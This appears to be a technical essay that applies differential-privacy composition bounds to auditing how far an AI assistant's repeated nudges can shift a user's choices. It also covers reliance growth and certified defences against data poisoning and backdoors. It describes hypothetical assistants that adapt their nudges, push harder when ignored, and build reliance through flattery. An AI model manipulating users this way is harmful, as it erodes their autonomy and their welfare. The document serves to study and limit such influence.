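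These refinements help only over long sequences. With a delta of 0.00001, basic composition gives the smaller total for up to 24 nudges of 0.05, and it needs no delta. At 25 nudges, the Rényi total is 1.23 and the basic total is 1.25. At 1,000 nudges, the Rényi total is 8.8 and the basic total is 50. The Rényi total also includes a drift term that grows in proportion to the number of nudges, and this term exceeds the square-root term after roughly 37,000 nudges.

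The Rényi total depends on the sum of the squared epsilons, so it is lower for many weak nudges than for a few strong ones with the same plain sum. Ten nudges of 0.5 and 100 nudges of 0.05 both have a plain sum of 5, but their squares add up to 2.5 and 0.25 respectively. The ten stronger nudges have a Rényi total of 8.8, the same as 1,000 nudges of 0.05, so the plain sum of 5 gives the auditor a tighter bound. Advanced accounting therefore helps little against an assistant that mostly stays neutral and occasionally pushes hard.

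### The exact worst case

Kairouz and colleagues found the smallest total that is valid for every sequence of steps with the same cap. They used the coin-flip survey technique from 1965, with its epsilon set to the cap. Running this survey once and processing the answer can simulate the outcomes of any other step with that epsilon. Processing cannot increase the difference between the two worlds, so no sequence of steps has a larger total than a sequence of equally many surveys. The probabilities for the surveys can be calculated by counting the yes answers.

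For influence, the survey corresponds to the nudge from 48.75% to 51.25%. In the form given by Murtagh and Vadhan (2016), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, the smallest delta for a chosen total epsilon E is

δ = (1 + e^ε)^(−k) × Σ over l of C(k, l) × (e^(lε) − e^(E + (k−l)ε))

Here C(k, l) is the number of ways to choose l of the k steps, and the sum includes only values of l for which the last bracket is positive. With 100 nudges of 0.05 and a delta of 0.00001, E is about 1.97. Murtagh and Vadhan also show that the exact calculation becomes intractable for long sequences of nudges with different strengths, although a computer can approximate the answer efficiently.

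An auditor who knows more about each nudge can lower the bound further. The lunch listings also satisfy bounded range, the stricter cap on log-odds shifts, so the log-ratios of the two dishes lie in an interval of width 0.05 instead of 0.10. Halving the width cuts the bounds from Hoeffding's lemma to a quarter of their size, so the average log-ratio per lunch is at most ε²/8. The Rényi total for 100 lunches drops to 1.23. Cesar and Rogers (2020), in *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating*, give the rule of thumb that, for steps fixed in advance, a bounded range of ε adds nearly the same amount to the total as an ordinary epsilon of half that size. They also bound the total for sequences in which only some of the steps satisfy the stricter condition.

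The same 100 nudges can therefore have any of the following totals. All except the first use a delta of 0.00001.

| Method | Total epsilon |
|---|---|
| Basic composition (delta of 0) | 5 |
| Advanced composition | 2.66 |
| Rényi composition | 2.52 |
| Rényi composition with a sharper conversion from Steinke | 2.17 |
| Optimal composition | 1.97 |
| Rényi composition, if the cap applies to log-odds | 1.23 |
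| The lunches exactly as described | 0.92 |

The auditor needs to know the woman's starting probability only for the last row. The other rows hold for any starting probability, even if it changes from day to day.

It can also help to cap total variation distance, the most a nudge can change the probability of any event. In *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints*, Cadir, Najib and Shkel (2026) calculate the exact total when every step obeys two caps at once. Suppose an auditor has established that each nudge has an epsilon of at most 0.05 and changes no event's probability by more than 1.25 percentage points. The worst nudge that satisfies both caps has its full effect about half the time and otherwise does nothing. Over 100 choices, the largest possible change in any event's probability is about 14 points, compared with about 20 under the epsilon cap alone. Cadir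 and colleagues find that cruder ways of combining two caps are close to the exact answer for a few steps but rapidly become less accurate as the number of steps grows.

### What the totals allow a person to do

A total epsilon of 2.52 allows an event to become about 12 times as likely. That barely restricts common events, since one with a 50% chance could rise to 96%. KL divergence gives a tighter bound for such events. Like the Rényi divergences, it adds up over steps, and for 100 nudges it is at most 0.125. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence, so the probability of any event about the whole sequence can shift by at most √0.0625, or 25 percentage points.

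Rare events need the opposite treatment. If something has a 0.1% chance in the reference world, a limit of 25 points would let it rise to 25.1%. The Rényi total limits it to 12.5 × 0.1% plus the delta of 0.001%, or about 1.25%. Mironov also gives an inequality that skips the conversion to epsilon and delta:

P(S) ≤ (e^(D_α) × Q(S))^((α−1)/α)

With a divergence of 0.125α and an order of about 7.4, the limit becomes 0.57%.

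We can check how close these limits are to the truth using a result from *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019). After many small steps, telling the two worlds apart becomes about as hard as telling apart two bell curves of the same width. The curves are half a standard deviation apart for 100 nudges that use the full epsilon of 0.05, and a quarter of a standard deviation apart for the lunches as described. The last two rows of the table below use this approximation. Each entry in the table is the highest chance an event can have with the AI, given its chance in the reference world.

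| Bound on 100 nudges | 0.1% event | 10% event | 50% event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 15% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Rényi total of 2.52 | 1.25% | 93% | 96% |
| KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality | 25% | 35% | 75% |
| Mironov's inequalities | 0.57% | 26% | 76% |
| Worst case for an epsilon of 0.05 | 0.48% | 22% | 69% |
| The lunches as described | 0.23% | 15% | 60% |

The first two rows are poor guides to common events, although privacy engineers usually report a single total epsilon. An influence auditor would do better to keep all the Rényi divergences and convert them only after she knows which event she cares about.

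In the lunch example, the event whose probability changes by the most percentage points is ordering the meat-free dish at least 51 times, which rises from 46% to 56%. The probability of ordering it at least 66 times rises from 0.09% to 0.20%. The restaurant would notice very little, because the expected number of meat-free lunches rises only from 50 to 51.25. Calculating that increase doesn't require a composition theorem, because expected numbers add up.

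The two kinds of total diverge as the sequence gets longer. Over 10,000 lunches, the woman would order the meat-free dish about 5,125 times instead of 5,000, still a difference of 1.25 percentage points. But chance variation in that count has a standard deviation of only 50, so an outsider who saw all the orders could tell with about 89% accuracy whether the assistant had been there. Composition theorems bound how easily an observer can detect the AI's influence from the whole sequence of choices. In privacy, detection is itself the harm, since an observer who can tell whether a record was in the data has learned the secret. But an AI's influence on a person's choices can be easy to detect and still matter little to the person, as it does here.

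### The condition behind the proofs

All these proofs rely on the condition that the cap holds after every possible history:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(next choice | earlier choices) / Q(next choice | earlier choices) ≤ e^ε

For privacy, Steinke states the equivalent requirement that the second algorithm must respect its cap for any fixed value of the first one's output. In the lunch example, if the woman has placed the same 99 orders with and without the assistant, her log-odds on day 100 must differ between the two cases by at most one nudge's worth.

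The condition allows her earlier choices to affect later ones, provided they do so equally in both worlds. Suppose she chooses freely for 51 days and then settles on whichever dish she has ordered more often. With the assistant, her chance of settling on the meat-free dish is about 57% instead of 50%, and the expected number of meat-free lunches is about 54, compared with the 51.25 given by the simple sum. The sum is too low because her habit amplifies the early nudges. The bounds in the table still hold, since the same past orders lead to the same habit in both worlds.

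The condition rules out carry-over that the record of choices does not capture. If the woman remembers the assistant's praise for the meat-free dish, then on day 100 she differs from her counterpart by all the praise she remembers, even though their past orders are identical. If half of each nudge's effect survived to the following day, half of that to the day after, and so on, the difference would approach 0.10, and the cap of 0.05 per choice would be too low by a factor of two. If nothing faded, the difference would reach 5 by day 100.

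Privacy engineers meet the condition by drawing fresh noise for each release. The sensitive data stay the same from one release to the next, but Murtagh and Vadhan's version of the composition game requires each round's randomness to be independent of that in earlier rounds. Earlier outputs then reveal nothing about the next round's noise, so the cap on the next algorithm applies whatever came before.

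Suppose instead that the two professors who published student counts had both added the same random number, say 2, to their true counts of 202 and 201. Readers would have seen 204 and 203. Neither figure would have revealed much by itself, but subtracting one from the other would have removed the noise and again exposed the student who left. No useful cap holds for the two releases together, even though each stays within its own cap.

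The randomness in a person's choices can carry over from one day to the next, because her mood may last for days and she remembers conversations. A lasting mood doesn't by itself invalidate the accounting, as long as it is equally likely in both worlds and the cap on each nudge holds for every mood she might be in. The accounting can fail when the AI changes her mood or leaves a memory behind. Whether the AI has these effects is an empirical question and probably depends on what it does. The order of a lunch menu seems easy to forget by the next day, but an argument for giving up meat is usually meant to last.

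An auditor can sometimes restore the condition by making the steps longer. If remarks affect a person only until the end of a conversation, the whole conversation can count as one step, with one cap covering all her choices in it. Vadhan and Wang (2021) prove in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* that this approach works for privacy systems that answer a series of questions and keep track of what came before. The optimal total holds even when an analyst alternates between several such systems, as long as each has a delta of 0. But each system must draw its own randomness independently. A person's responses to a lunch app and a careers assistant on the same day may not meet that requirement, because she brings the same mood and memory to both.

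Another possible repair is to add her memories to the record, so that the earlier choices and memories together determine how she starts each day. Multiplying the ratios then works again, but the cap on each step has to cover the new memory as well as the choice. A clear memory of the assistant praising a dish has zero probability in a world without the assistant, so no finite epsilon covers it.

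## One decision after many nudges

The woman with the job offer decides only once, so an auditor needs to consider only how far the 100 remarks have moved her by the time she answers. The auditor doesn't have to follow her memory from one choice to the next.

In this case there is one output, her answer, and 100 inputs differ, one for each remark. Privacy researchers have a rule for this called group privacy, which limits what a single analysis can reveal about a group of people whose records all change together. The composition theorems do not fit here because they cover many outputs from data that differ in one record, like the 100 lunch orders and the one AI.

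### Switching the remarks on one at a time

Imagine 101 versions of her situation. In version 0 the assistant makes none of the remarks, in version 1 it makes only the first, in version 2 the first two, and so on up to all 100. Write P_i for her chance of accepting in version i. Neighbouring versions differ by a single remark, so if each remark has an epsilon of ε,

P₁ ≤ e^ε P₀

P₂ ≤ e^ε P₁ ≤ e^(2ε) P₀

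and after k steps

P_k ≤ e^(kε) P₀

The same chain limits her chance of turning the job down. This is the group bound. For 100 remarks with an epsilon of 0.05 each, it gives a total epsilon of 5.

For the lunches, allowing a small delta reduced this total to about 2, because the log-ratios of the 100 separate choices mostly cancelled. The job decision involves only one random draw, and all 100 remarks have shifted its odds in the same direction, so nothing cancels.

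Caps on log-odds shifts also add up along the chain. If each of 100 remarks can raise the log-odds of her decision by at most 0.05, together they can raise a 50% chance to at most 99.3%, or a 1% chance to at most 60%. Her chance reaches the limit if the effects add up in full, so proving a lower limit would require further assumptions about how she responds. Nudges of the same strength, spread over 100 lunches, produced only 1.25 extra meat-free meals.

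Dong and colleagues give both rules in their work on bell curves. If changing one record moves the curves for the two worlds μ standard deviations apart, changing k records moves them kμ apart, while releasing k outputs with one record changed moves them only √k × μ apart. With μ = 0.05 and k = 100, the distances are 5 and 0.5. Dong and colleagues also prove that the group bound, kμ, cannot be improved in general. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* applies the same linear rule to bounded range, the stricter cap on log-odds shifts, for groups of k records in a dataset split into separate parts.

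That paper also converts a log-odds cap of ν into a limit on how far any probability can move:

(e^(ν/2) − 1) / (e^(ν/2) + 1)

For one nudge of 0.05, the limit is 1.25 percentage points. For 100 nudges on the same decision, it is 84.8 points, enough to raise a woman's chance of accepting from 7.6% to 92.4%. Adding 1.25 points 100 times would give 125 points, which sets no limit because a probability cannot change by more than 100 points.

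Deltas grow faster than epsilons. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, use the group bound in the form

total delta = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

Each link in the chain multiplies the total delta from the earlier links by e^ε and then adds its own delta. If each of the 100 remarks has a delta of 0.00001, the total is about 0.029, whereas simply adding the deltas would give 0.001.

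Breaking a strong argument into small pieces brings no discount here, because only the plain sum of the epsilons counts.

### Leanings that wander or fade

The combined effect of the remarks can again grow with only the square root of their number if her leaning towards the job also changes at random along the way. In a simple model, her leaning starts at zero. With each remark, it rises by 0.05 and also takes a random step, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. She accepts if it ends above zero. After 100 remarks, the rises add up to 5. The random steps partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of √100, or 10. The remarks have therefore moved her final leaning by half a standard deviation, which raises her chance of accepting from 50% to about 69%.

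This follows from composition. An observer who could read her leaning after every step would have 100 noisy readings, each shifted by 0.05 standard deviations between the two worlds. By the composition rule, the full set of readings puts the worlds 0.5 standard deviations apart. Her decision depends only on the last reading, so by the post-processing property it cannot differ more between the worlds than the full set does.

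But the random steps in this model are 20 times as large as the pushes. If we read her leaning as log-odds, then even without the assistant she would have a 65% chance of ending up more than 99% sure of her answer, one way or the other. Many people's views on a job offer are probably steadier than that. If the random steps change her log-odds by only 0.1 each and she then makes a logit choice, the 100 remarks raise her chance of accepting to 98.9%, almost as high as with no random steps. Even the larger random steps only delay the effect, since 1,000 remarks would raise her chance to 94%.

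The cause of the random steps also matters. They may come from events that would have happened anyway, such as a visit from a friend or a bad week at work. If so, the remarks move her leaning by the full 5 whichever events occur, and in 19 out of 100 possible courses of events this turns a no into a yes. The 69% is her chance of a yes before anyone knows what will happen, so it understates the effect on her when the remarks change her decision.

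Forgetting sets a firmer limit. If each push loses a tenth of its remaining strength at every step, the total approaches

0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5

Measured in log-odds, this raises her chance of accepting from 50% to about 62%. The total reaches nine-tenths of this limit within 22 remarks, and further remarks add almost nothing, however many there are. If the assistant then drops the subject for ten steps before she decides, her chance falls back to about 54%. But the result is sensitive to the rate of forgetting. If each push loses only a hundredth of its strength per step, 100 remarks add 3.17 to her log-odds and raise her chance to 96%.

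| How the pushes accumulate | After 10 remarks | After 100 remarks | After 1,000 remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up in full | 62% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| Her leaning also wanders, with steps 20 times the push | 56% | 69% | 94% |
| Each push fades by a tenth per step | 58% | 62% | 62% |

After ten remarks, the three models differ by only six percentage points, so it would be hard to tell them apart in a short experiment. After 100 remarks, they differ by 37 points.

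Privacy loss can level off in a similar way. Noisy stochastic gradient descent, a common way to train models on sensitive data, adjusts the model in many small steps and adds random noise. In earlier analyses, the calculated privacy loss kept growing with the number of steps. Altschuler and Talwar (2022) prove in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* that it stops growing after a short initial period, for smooth convex training problems in which the model's settings stay within fixed limits. A leaning that wanders and fades behaves much like this. If it takes random steps of size 1 and loses a tenth of its value per step, the shift settles at 0.5 and the standard deviation at about 2.3, so her chance of accepting never rises above about 59%.

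### Carry-over in a sequence of choices

The group bound also shows what happens to the lunches if the nudges last. Let the app praise the meat-free dish every morning, and let the woman forget none of it. On day t, she chooses under the influence of t nudges, so that day's choice has an epsilon of up to 0.05t. Basic composition then adds up the days:

0.05 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 252.5

A total epsilon of 252.5 allows an event to become about 10^110 times as likely, which rules out nothing of practical interest. Rényi composition gives an even looser bound, with a drift term of 423 alone, because it depends on the squares of the daily epsilons, which are now large.

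Kanwal and Tran reached the same figure for their budget by counting each lasting remark more than once. Here the repetition is justified because each remembered nudge affects many choices.

An auditor can still calculate a useful bound for each day separately. The last lunch has a total epsilon of 5, the same as the job decision. If the woman would order the meat-free dish half the time without the app, and each nudge adds at most 0.05 to her log-odds, she orders it on average on at most 86.5 of the 100 days. If each nudge's effect fades by a tenth per day, the limit falls to about 61. With that fading, the basic total for the whole sequence is 45.5, still far too large to be informative.

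### Remarks that work together

The step-by-step argument works only if the limit on each remark's effect holds given what the assistant has already said. Suppose the assistant tells the woman that a clinic in the other city treats her son's rare illness. This alone doesn't affect her decision, because she assumes they could travel there for appointments. In another conversation, it mentions that the clinic accepts only residents of that city. This wouldn't affect her decision either if she didn't know the clinic treats the illness. Together, the two remarks raise her chance of accepting the job from 50% to 99%.

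An auditor who tested each remark alone would measure an epsilon of 0 for both and wrongly conclude that the total was 0. In the chain of versions, adding the first remark changes nothing, but adding the second to the first shifts her log-odds by 4.6, so the total is 4.6. The cap on each remark therefore has to hold when that remark is added to the ones she has already heard.

Testing the effect of leaving out one remark does not solve the problem. The table compares the clinic remarks with two remarks that both make the same decisive point, for instance that the job would double her salary.

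| What she hears | Clinic remarks | Salary remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither remark | 50% | 50% |
| Only the first | 50% | 99% |
| Only the second | 50% | 99% |
| Both | 99% | 99% |

Leaving out either clinic remark lowers her log-odds by 4.6, so the two effects add up to 9.2, twice the true total. Leaving out either salary remark changes nothing, so the effects add up to 0, although the two remarks together shift her log-odds by 4.6. In both cases, introducing the remarks one at a time and summing the changes gives the correct total of 4.6.

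A privacy guarantee covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, so its cap holds whatever the other records contain. A single comparison between a world with the AI and one without it doesn't guarantee this. The chain for 100 remarks needs only 100 caps, one for each step, rather than one for each of the roughly 10^30 possible combinations. But an auditor who doesn't know in advance which remarks the woman will hear needs a cap for each remark that holds whatever other remarks she hears.

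Weaker interactions matter too. If each remark is 5% less effective than the one before, 100 remarks add only about 1 to her log-odds and take her chance to 73%, but if each is 5% more effective, they add 130. The first remark adds 0.05 in both cases, so we can't tell the cases apart by measuring that remark alone.

### The precedent in data poisoning

Security researchers already use the group bound to limit deliberate influence. In a data poisoning attack, someone alters part of a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model does. If the training method is differentially private, no single record can change the result much, and the group bound limits how much an attacker can change it by altering k records. The trained model corresponds to the woman's decision, and the altered records to the remarks.

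The online essay *Differential privacy and data poisoning* explains this idea using a film-rating service with about 500,000 users and 20,000 films. The average film has only 5,000 ratings, so if 1% of users were malicious, they could drown out a film's honest ratings. The essay notes that the guarantee's main weakness is that the attacker chooses the size of the group. The guarantee may still be useful where each fake account costs money. An AI assistant can make another remark at almost no cost, so a cap on the influence of each remark needs a cap on the number of remarks too.

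Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned the idea into theorems. They give the attacker a cost that is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. Write J for the expected cost with clean data and J′ for the expected cost after the attacker has changed at most k records. If the cost is never negative and delta is 0, they prove, by changing one record at a time, that

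J′ ≥ e^(−kε) × J

To cut the expected cost to 1/τ of its original value, the attacker therefore has to change at least ln(τ)/ε records.

To apply this formula to the job offer, let the cost be 1 if the woman turns the job down and 0 if she accepts. The expected cost is then her chance of turning it down. Lowering that chance from 50% to 5% takes at least ln(10)/0.05 remarks, which rounds up to 47. If each remark adds exactly 0.05 to her log-odds of accepting, it takes 59. With a delta of 0, no number of remarks can reduce the chance to zero. With a delta of 0.00001 per remark, the corresponding result from Ma and colleagues no longer rules this out once there are 157 remarks.

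They also attacked two standard kinds of private learner, and the attacks became more effective as more records were altered. On one task with 317 training points and an epsilon of 0.1, the attack cost was 3.43 with ten points altered and 1.20 with all of them altered. The bound would have allowed a far larger reduction. Ma and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because the bound is based only on the privacy guarantee, not on how the learner works, or because their attacks were not the strongest possible. The group bound is likewise a ceiling on what 100 remarks could do to a person, and their actual effect may be much smaller.

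Poisoning research also asks how many altered inputs a decision can withstand. Xie and colleagues study federated learning, in which many users train a shared model without handing over their data. They prove that the model's prediction stays the same as long as the number of malicious users is below

K = 1/(2ε) × ln[(F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ)]

F_A is the model's expected confidence in its first choice, and F_B is its expected confidence in the runner-up. The result holds for any method of attack. Suppose the woman has an 80% chance of turning the job down and a 20% chance of accepting it. With an epsilon of 0.05 and a delta of 0, K is 13.9, so 13 remarks cannot make her more likely to accept than decline. If the cap applies to log-odds, even 27 remarks cannot do so.

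In their experiments, stronger privacy made predictions more robust only up to a point. The added noise weakened each attacker, but too much noise also narrowed the gap between the model's first choice and the runner-up. For a person whose choices follow a logit model, the two effects cancel exactly. If her choices become twice as random, each remark shifts her log-odds by half as much, but her original preference is also half as strong in log-odds, so reversing it takes the same number of remarks.

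Specialists have also made mistakes with group bounds. Noisy gradient descent trains on a random batch of records at each step. If an attacker has altered many records, several can land in the same batch and push the model in the same direction. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) corrects an earlier analysis by Liu and colleagues that did not account for how this effect grows with the number of altered records. A valid total needs the group bound within each step and a composition theorem across the steps, as it does for lunches with lasting nudges.

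A different defence limits how many parts of the system an attacker can reach. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe voting as the most popular way to get guarantees against poisoning. In one version, the designer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. An attacker who alters ten records can then corrupt at most ten of the models, however extreme the changes. A person who asked 100 independent advisers and followed the majority would have similar protection against an AI that controlled ten of them, but she would have none if all the advice came from one assistant.

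## An AI that adapts and a user who comes to rely on it

So far, the auditor has known the size of every nudge in advance. This is harder with a conversational assistant, which can choose a different or stronger nudge based on the user's last choice. Its nudges may also change the user, so that the same remark influences her more in June than it did in January.

Ordinary composition theorems already cover an assistant that adapts its nudges to a user's responses, because they let the adversary see all earlier outputs before choosing the next algorithm. Suppose the lunch app praises the taste of the meat-free dish on Monday. The user orders steak, so the app mentions the price on Tuesday and her health on Wednesday. If each remark has an epsilon of at most 0.05 after every possible history, the total for 100 lunches is still at most 5 by plain addition and about 2 by optimal composition, however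 the app picks its remarks.

### Nudges that grow stronger or weaker

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) point out in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* that those theorems require the number of steps and the epsilon of each step to be fixed before the process starts. They don't cover an app that pushes harder every time she orders steak, or one that keeps making remarks until she has ordered the meat-free dish three days running. Nobody can state the total in advance, because it depends on choices she has not made yet.

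They propose two procedures for such cases. A filter starts with a fixed budget and stops the process before any step that would take the total over it. An odometer has no budget and shows an upper bound on the total so far after every step.

This example applies a privacy filter with a budget of 1.0 to an app that pushes harder after the user ignores it and eases off after she complies.

| Day | Epsilon of the planned nudge | Total if the app goes ahead | Filter | Her order |
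|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.10 | 0.10 | continue | steak |
| Tuesday | 0.20 | 0.30 | continue | steak |
| Wednesday | 0.40 | 0.70 | continue | meat-free |
| Thursday | 0.05 | 0.75 | continue | steak |
| Friday | 0.40 | 1.15 | stop | |

On Friday, the app can still replace its planned nudge with one of 0.25 or less. Once the total reaches 1.0, the app has to show a neutral list every day. An odometer for the same week would have read 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.75.

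Rogers and colleagues prove that adding up the epsilons this way is valid for both procedures. Different choices on Monday and Tuesday would have led to different nudges on Wednesday, but for every possible sequence of choices, the log-ratio is at most the sum of the epsilons in that sequence. The filter keeps every such sum at or below 1.0, so over the whole period, the chance of an event that is 50% in the reference world can rise to at most 82%.

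Advanced composition cannot be used as a running total in the same way. Its square-root term allows for chance deviations at the end of a sequence of fixed length, but someone who checks the log-ratio after every step can stop when it happens to be unusually high. Repeated statistical testing has the same problem. A researcher who tests at the 5% level after each of 100 observations, and stops at the first positive result, will report a nonexistent effect more than a third of the time. Rogers and colleagues prove that any odometer must therefore be slightly looser than advanced composition, although the gap almost disappears for the very small deltas that privacy engineers normally use.

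A filter avoids the extra cost because its limit does not move. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, show that an auditor can simply add up the Rényi divergences of the steps at a chosen order α and stop before the sum exceeds a budget B. To see why, let R be the probability of the choices so far with the AI divided by their probability in the reference world, and let S be the sum of the divergences so far. Consider the quantity

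M = R^α × e^(−(α−1)S)

M starts at 1. A step with divergence ρ multiplies the average of R^α in the reference world by at most e^((α−1)ρ), and adding ρ to S cancels that maximum increase. The average of M therefore never exceeds 1, no matter when the process stops. Since S never exceeds B, the average of R^α is at most e^((α−1)B), so the whole sequence has a divergence of at most B. This argument works only if the auditor knows ρ, or an upper bound on it, before the step.

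Feldman and Zrnic also convert this into a filter for a total epsilon of E with an allowance of δ. It stops when

½ × (ε₁² + ε₂² + …) > (√(ln(1/δ) + E) − √ln(1/δ))²

With a budget of 3 and a delta of 0.00001, this filter allows 138 nudges of 0.05, the same number as if the auditor had fixed them all in advance. The plain sum allows 60, and the more complicated filter that Rogers and colleagues had derived from advanced composition allows 61. But with a budget of 1.0, the Rényi filter allows only 16 nudges, compared with 20 for the plain sum. It would also have stopped the table's app on Tuesday, because squaring makes strong nudges use up more of the budget.

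Feldman and Zrnic keep a separate account for each person, since people differ in how much an analysis reveals about them. Someone whose income is close to the neighbourhood average barely affects the published average, so she uses little of her budget. Similarly, an app that lists the meat-free dish first would use none of a lifelong vegetarian's budget. Each person's device could run her filter, because the decision to stop depends only on her own data and on outputs that everyone can see. Feldman and Zrnic warn that these personal totals are sensitive. For influence, a list of them would show a manipulator who is easiest to sway.

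### When a more exact filter fails

In February 2026, two groups independently showed that a method called the natural filter can let through too much influence. An auditor might use this filter to improve on recording a single number for each nudge. It takes the full distribution of each nudge's log-ratio, combines these distributions exactly, and stops when the combination exceeds the budget.

An example with exaggerated numbers shows how. Suppose the budget allows any event to become 1.5 times as likely, plus a delta of 0.25. An assistant first raises the chance that a diner orders soup instead of salad from 40% to 60%. It can then use one of two nudges for the main course. A steady nudge raises the chance that she orders the meat-free dish from 30% to 70%. A rare nudge has no effect 75% of the time, but otherwise gets her to order an expensive off-menu dish that she would never have ordered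 without the assistant. Following the soup nudge with either of these uses exactly the full delta of 0.25, so the natural filter accepts either.

Suppose the assistant uses the steady nudge if she orders soup and the rare nudge if she orders salad. Without the assistant, the chance that she has either soup and the meat-free dish or salad and the off-menu dish is 40% × 30%, or 12%. The budget allows this to rise to 1.5 × 12% + 25%, or 43%, but with the assistant it is 60% × 70% + 40% × 25%, or 52%. The filter checked each path separately, but the assistant used her first choice to pick the nudge that would have more effect at that point.

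This cannot happen if one of the available nudges is at least as strong as the other in every respect. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, apart from some degenerate cases, the natural filter is valid for every budget only if all combinations of steps can be ranked from weakest to strongest in this way. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the same condition and shows that the filter fails even for the noisy training steps that are standard in private machine learning. Filters based on epsilon or on a Rényi divergence of fixed order avoid the problem because single numbers can always be ranked. Filters for steps that shift a bell curve by a known distance also avoid it.

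For steps that look equally strong when the two worlds are swapped, Regehr and colleagues prove that the actual guarantee is worse than the intended one by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. They also propose a fix, the residue filter, which sets a smaller budget after each step so that the new budget and the step just taken fit together within the old one. Suppose the budget is a gap of half a standard deviation between two bell curves. An earlier filter for such budgets would allow 63 nudges of 0.05 standard deviations each. By Regehr and colleagues' approximation for small steps, the residue filter would allow about 100 on average, as many as if the nudge sizes had been fixed in advance.

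These refinements matter to privacy engineers, but an influence auditor would have one reliable number per nudge at best, so the plain sum and the Rényi filter are more realistic tools for her.

### When reliance grows

All of these filters need a cap on the next nudge's effect before it happens. Suppose an auditor has measured an epsilon of 0.05 for the app's remarks and enters 0.05 for each one. With a budget of 1.0, her filter allows 20 remarks. If each remark also makes the user 5% more susceptible to the next, the true epsilons of those 20 remarks add up to 1.65, and the filter should have stopped after 14. The filter adds correctly, but the auditor keeps entering 0.05 after the true epsilon has risen.

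Oberman models one way in which this could happen. A driver starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she follows them turn by turn and could not find the route alone. Write r for her reliance level, the probability that she follows the next message. Let g be the growth that a message causes and d the rate at which reliance decays. Then

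new r = (1 − d) × r + g × (1 − r)

The factor 1 − r is the room left for reliance to grow, so r never exceeds 1. With constant g and d and a starting level of zero, reliance after t messages is

r = g/(g + d) × (1 − (1 − g − d)^t)

and it approaches g/(g + d). The table uses a growth of 0.01 per message.

| Decay per message | After 10 messages | After 100 messages | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|
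| 0 | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.09 | 7% | 10% | 10% |

Suppose the lunch app's recommendations work like this, with no decay, and always favour the meat-free dish. On the first day, the woman ignores the app and has a 50% chance of ordering that dish. After 100 recommendations, that chance is 82%. Over the 100 lunches, she orders it about 68 times on average, compared with 51 when the effect of each listing stayed the same.

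A safety check at launch would have found nothing wrong. Oberman considers a check that certifies the user's initial reliance and requires each message to shift her behaviour by no more than her current reliance. Every message passes, because its effect cannot exceed the probability that she follows it, but that probability can rise. Oberman proves that no limit calculated from initial reliance alone, without regard to how long the relationship will matter, can rule out a nearly total loss.

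The proof uses a person who, if left alone, would always choose a hard but worthwhile task, and an advisor that recommends an easy, worthless one. At reliance r, she is guaranteed only a fraction 1 − r of the value she would have got alone. With the growth rate in the table and no decay, this fraction falls from 100% to 37% in 100 messages.

A message can also build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. Flattering a driver about the route she has already chosen doesn't change her drive that day, so a filter that measures only the effect on her next choice would record no influence. The effect appears later, when she follows a recommendation she would once have questioned.

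Oberman calls the equation "deliberately a caricature", and the growth and decay rates here are illustrative, not measured. The model includes only compliance, so it leaves out a driver who sees an unexpected turn on the screen, infers there is traffic ahead and takes a third route of her own. It also assumes that what the person wants and how well she would manage alone don't change. If her sense of direction fades through disuse, the reference world becomes ambiguous, because an auditor could compare her with the driver she used to be or with the driver she would be if she lost the app today.

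### What a lasting cap on reliance can do

A stronger safeguard would keep reliance below some level R throughout the relationship, whatever the advisor does. Oberman gives each round a value between 0 and 1 and discounts later rounds by a factor γ per round. If the person keeps following her own best plan whenever she does not defer to the advisor, the cap limits her total loss to

R / (1 − γ)²

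With γ at 0.9, the maximum possible value is 10, and a reliance cap of 5% limits the loss to 5, half of that maximum. The bound is this large because each round has a 5% chance of a bad turn, and a single bad turn may ruin all the rounds that follow. With γ at 0.99, even a cap of 1% gives no guarantee. For lunches, where one day's order does not constrain the next, a 5% cap limits the loss to 5% of each day's value.

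A cap on reliance does not protect the position a person has already reached. Suppose she has savings that she would never cash in on her own, and the advisor recommends cashing them in at every opportunity. With reliance held at exactly 5%, the probability that she still has her savings is 49% after 14 rounds and 0.6% after 100. Once she cashes them in, the money is gone, even though her reliance has stayed low and she remains as free as ever to decide what to do next. Oberman's loss bound still holds because it discounts later losses. With γ at 0.9, the discounted loss is 3.1 out of 10.

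Privacy accounting can still handle reliance if someone knows its current level. A person who follows a message with probability r satisfies the translated privacy condition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of r. Over many rounds, the probability that she has never followed the advice is the product of the 1 − r factors from each round. The probability of any event can differ from its probability in the reference world by at most one minus that product. Regehr and colleagues prove that the natural filter is valid for a class of steps that includes these. With the growth rate in the table and no decay, the limit on the difference in probability passes 50 percentage points at the thirteenth message.

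This bound is very conservative because it allows for advice that sends her somewhere she would never have gone. A constant reliance of 2.5% over 100 lunches gives a limit of 92 points, although the true difference for the original lunch nudges is only about 10. A filter can also account for changes in susceptibility only if someone measures susceptibility, or a reliable upper bound on it, before every step, and such measurements are hard to make even once.

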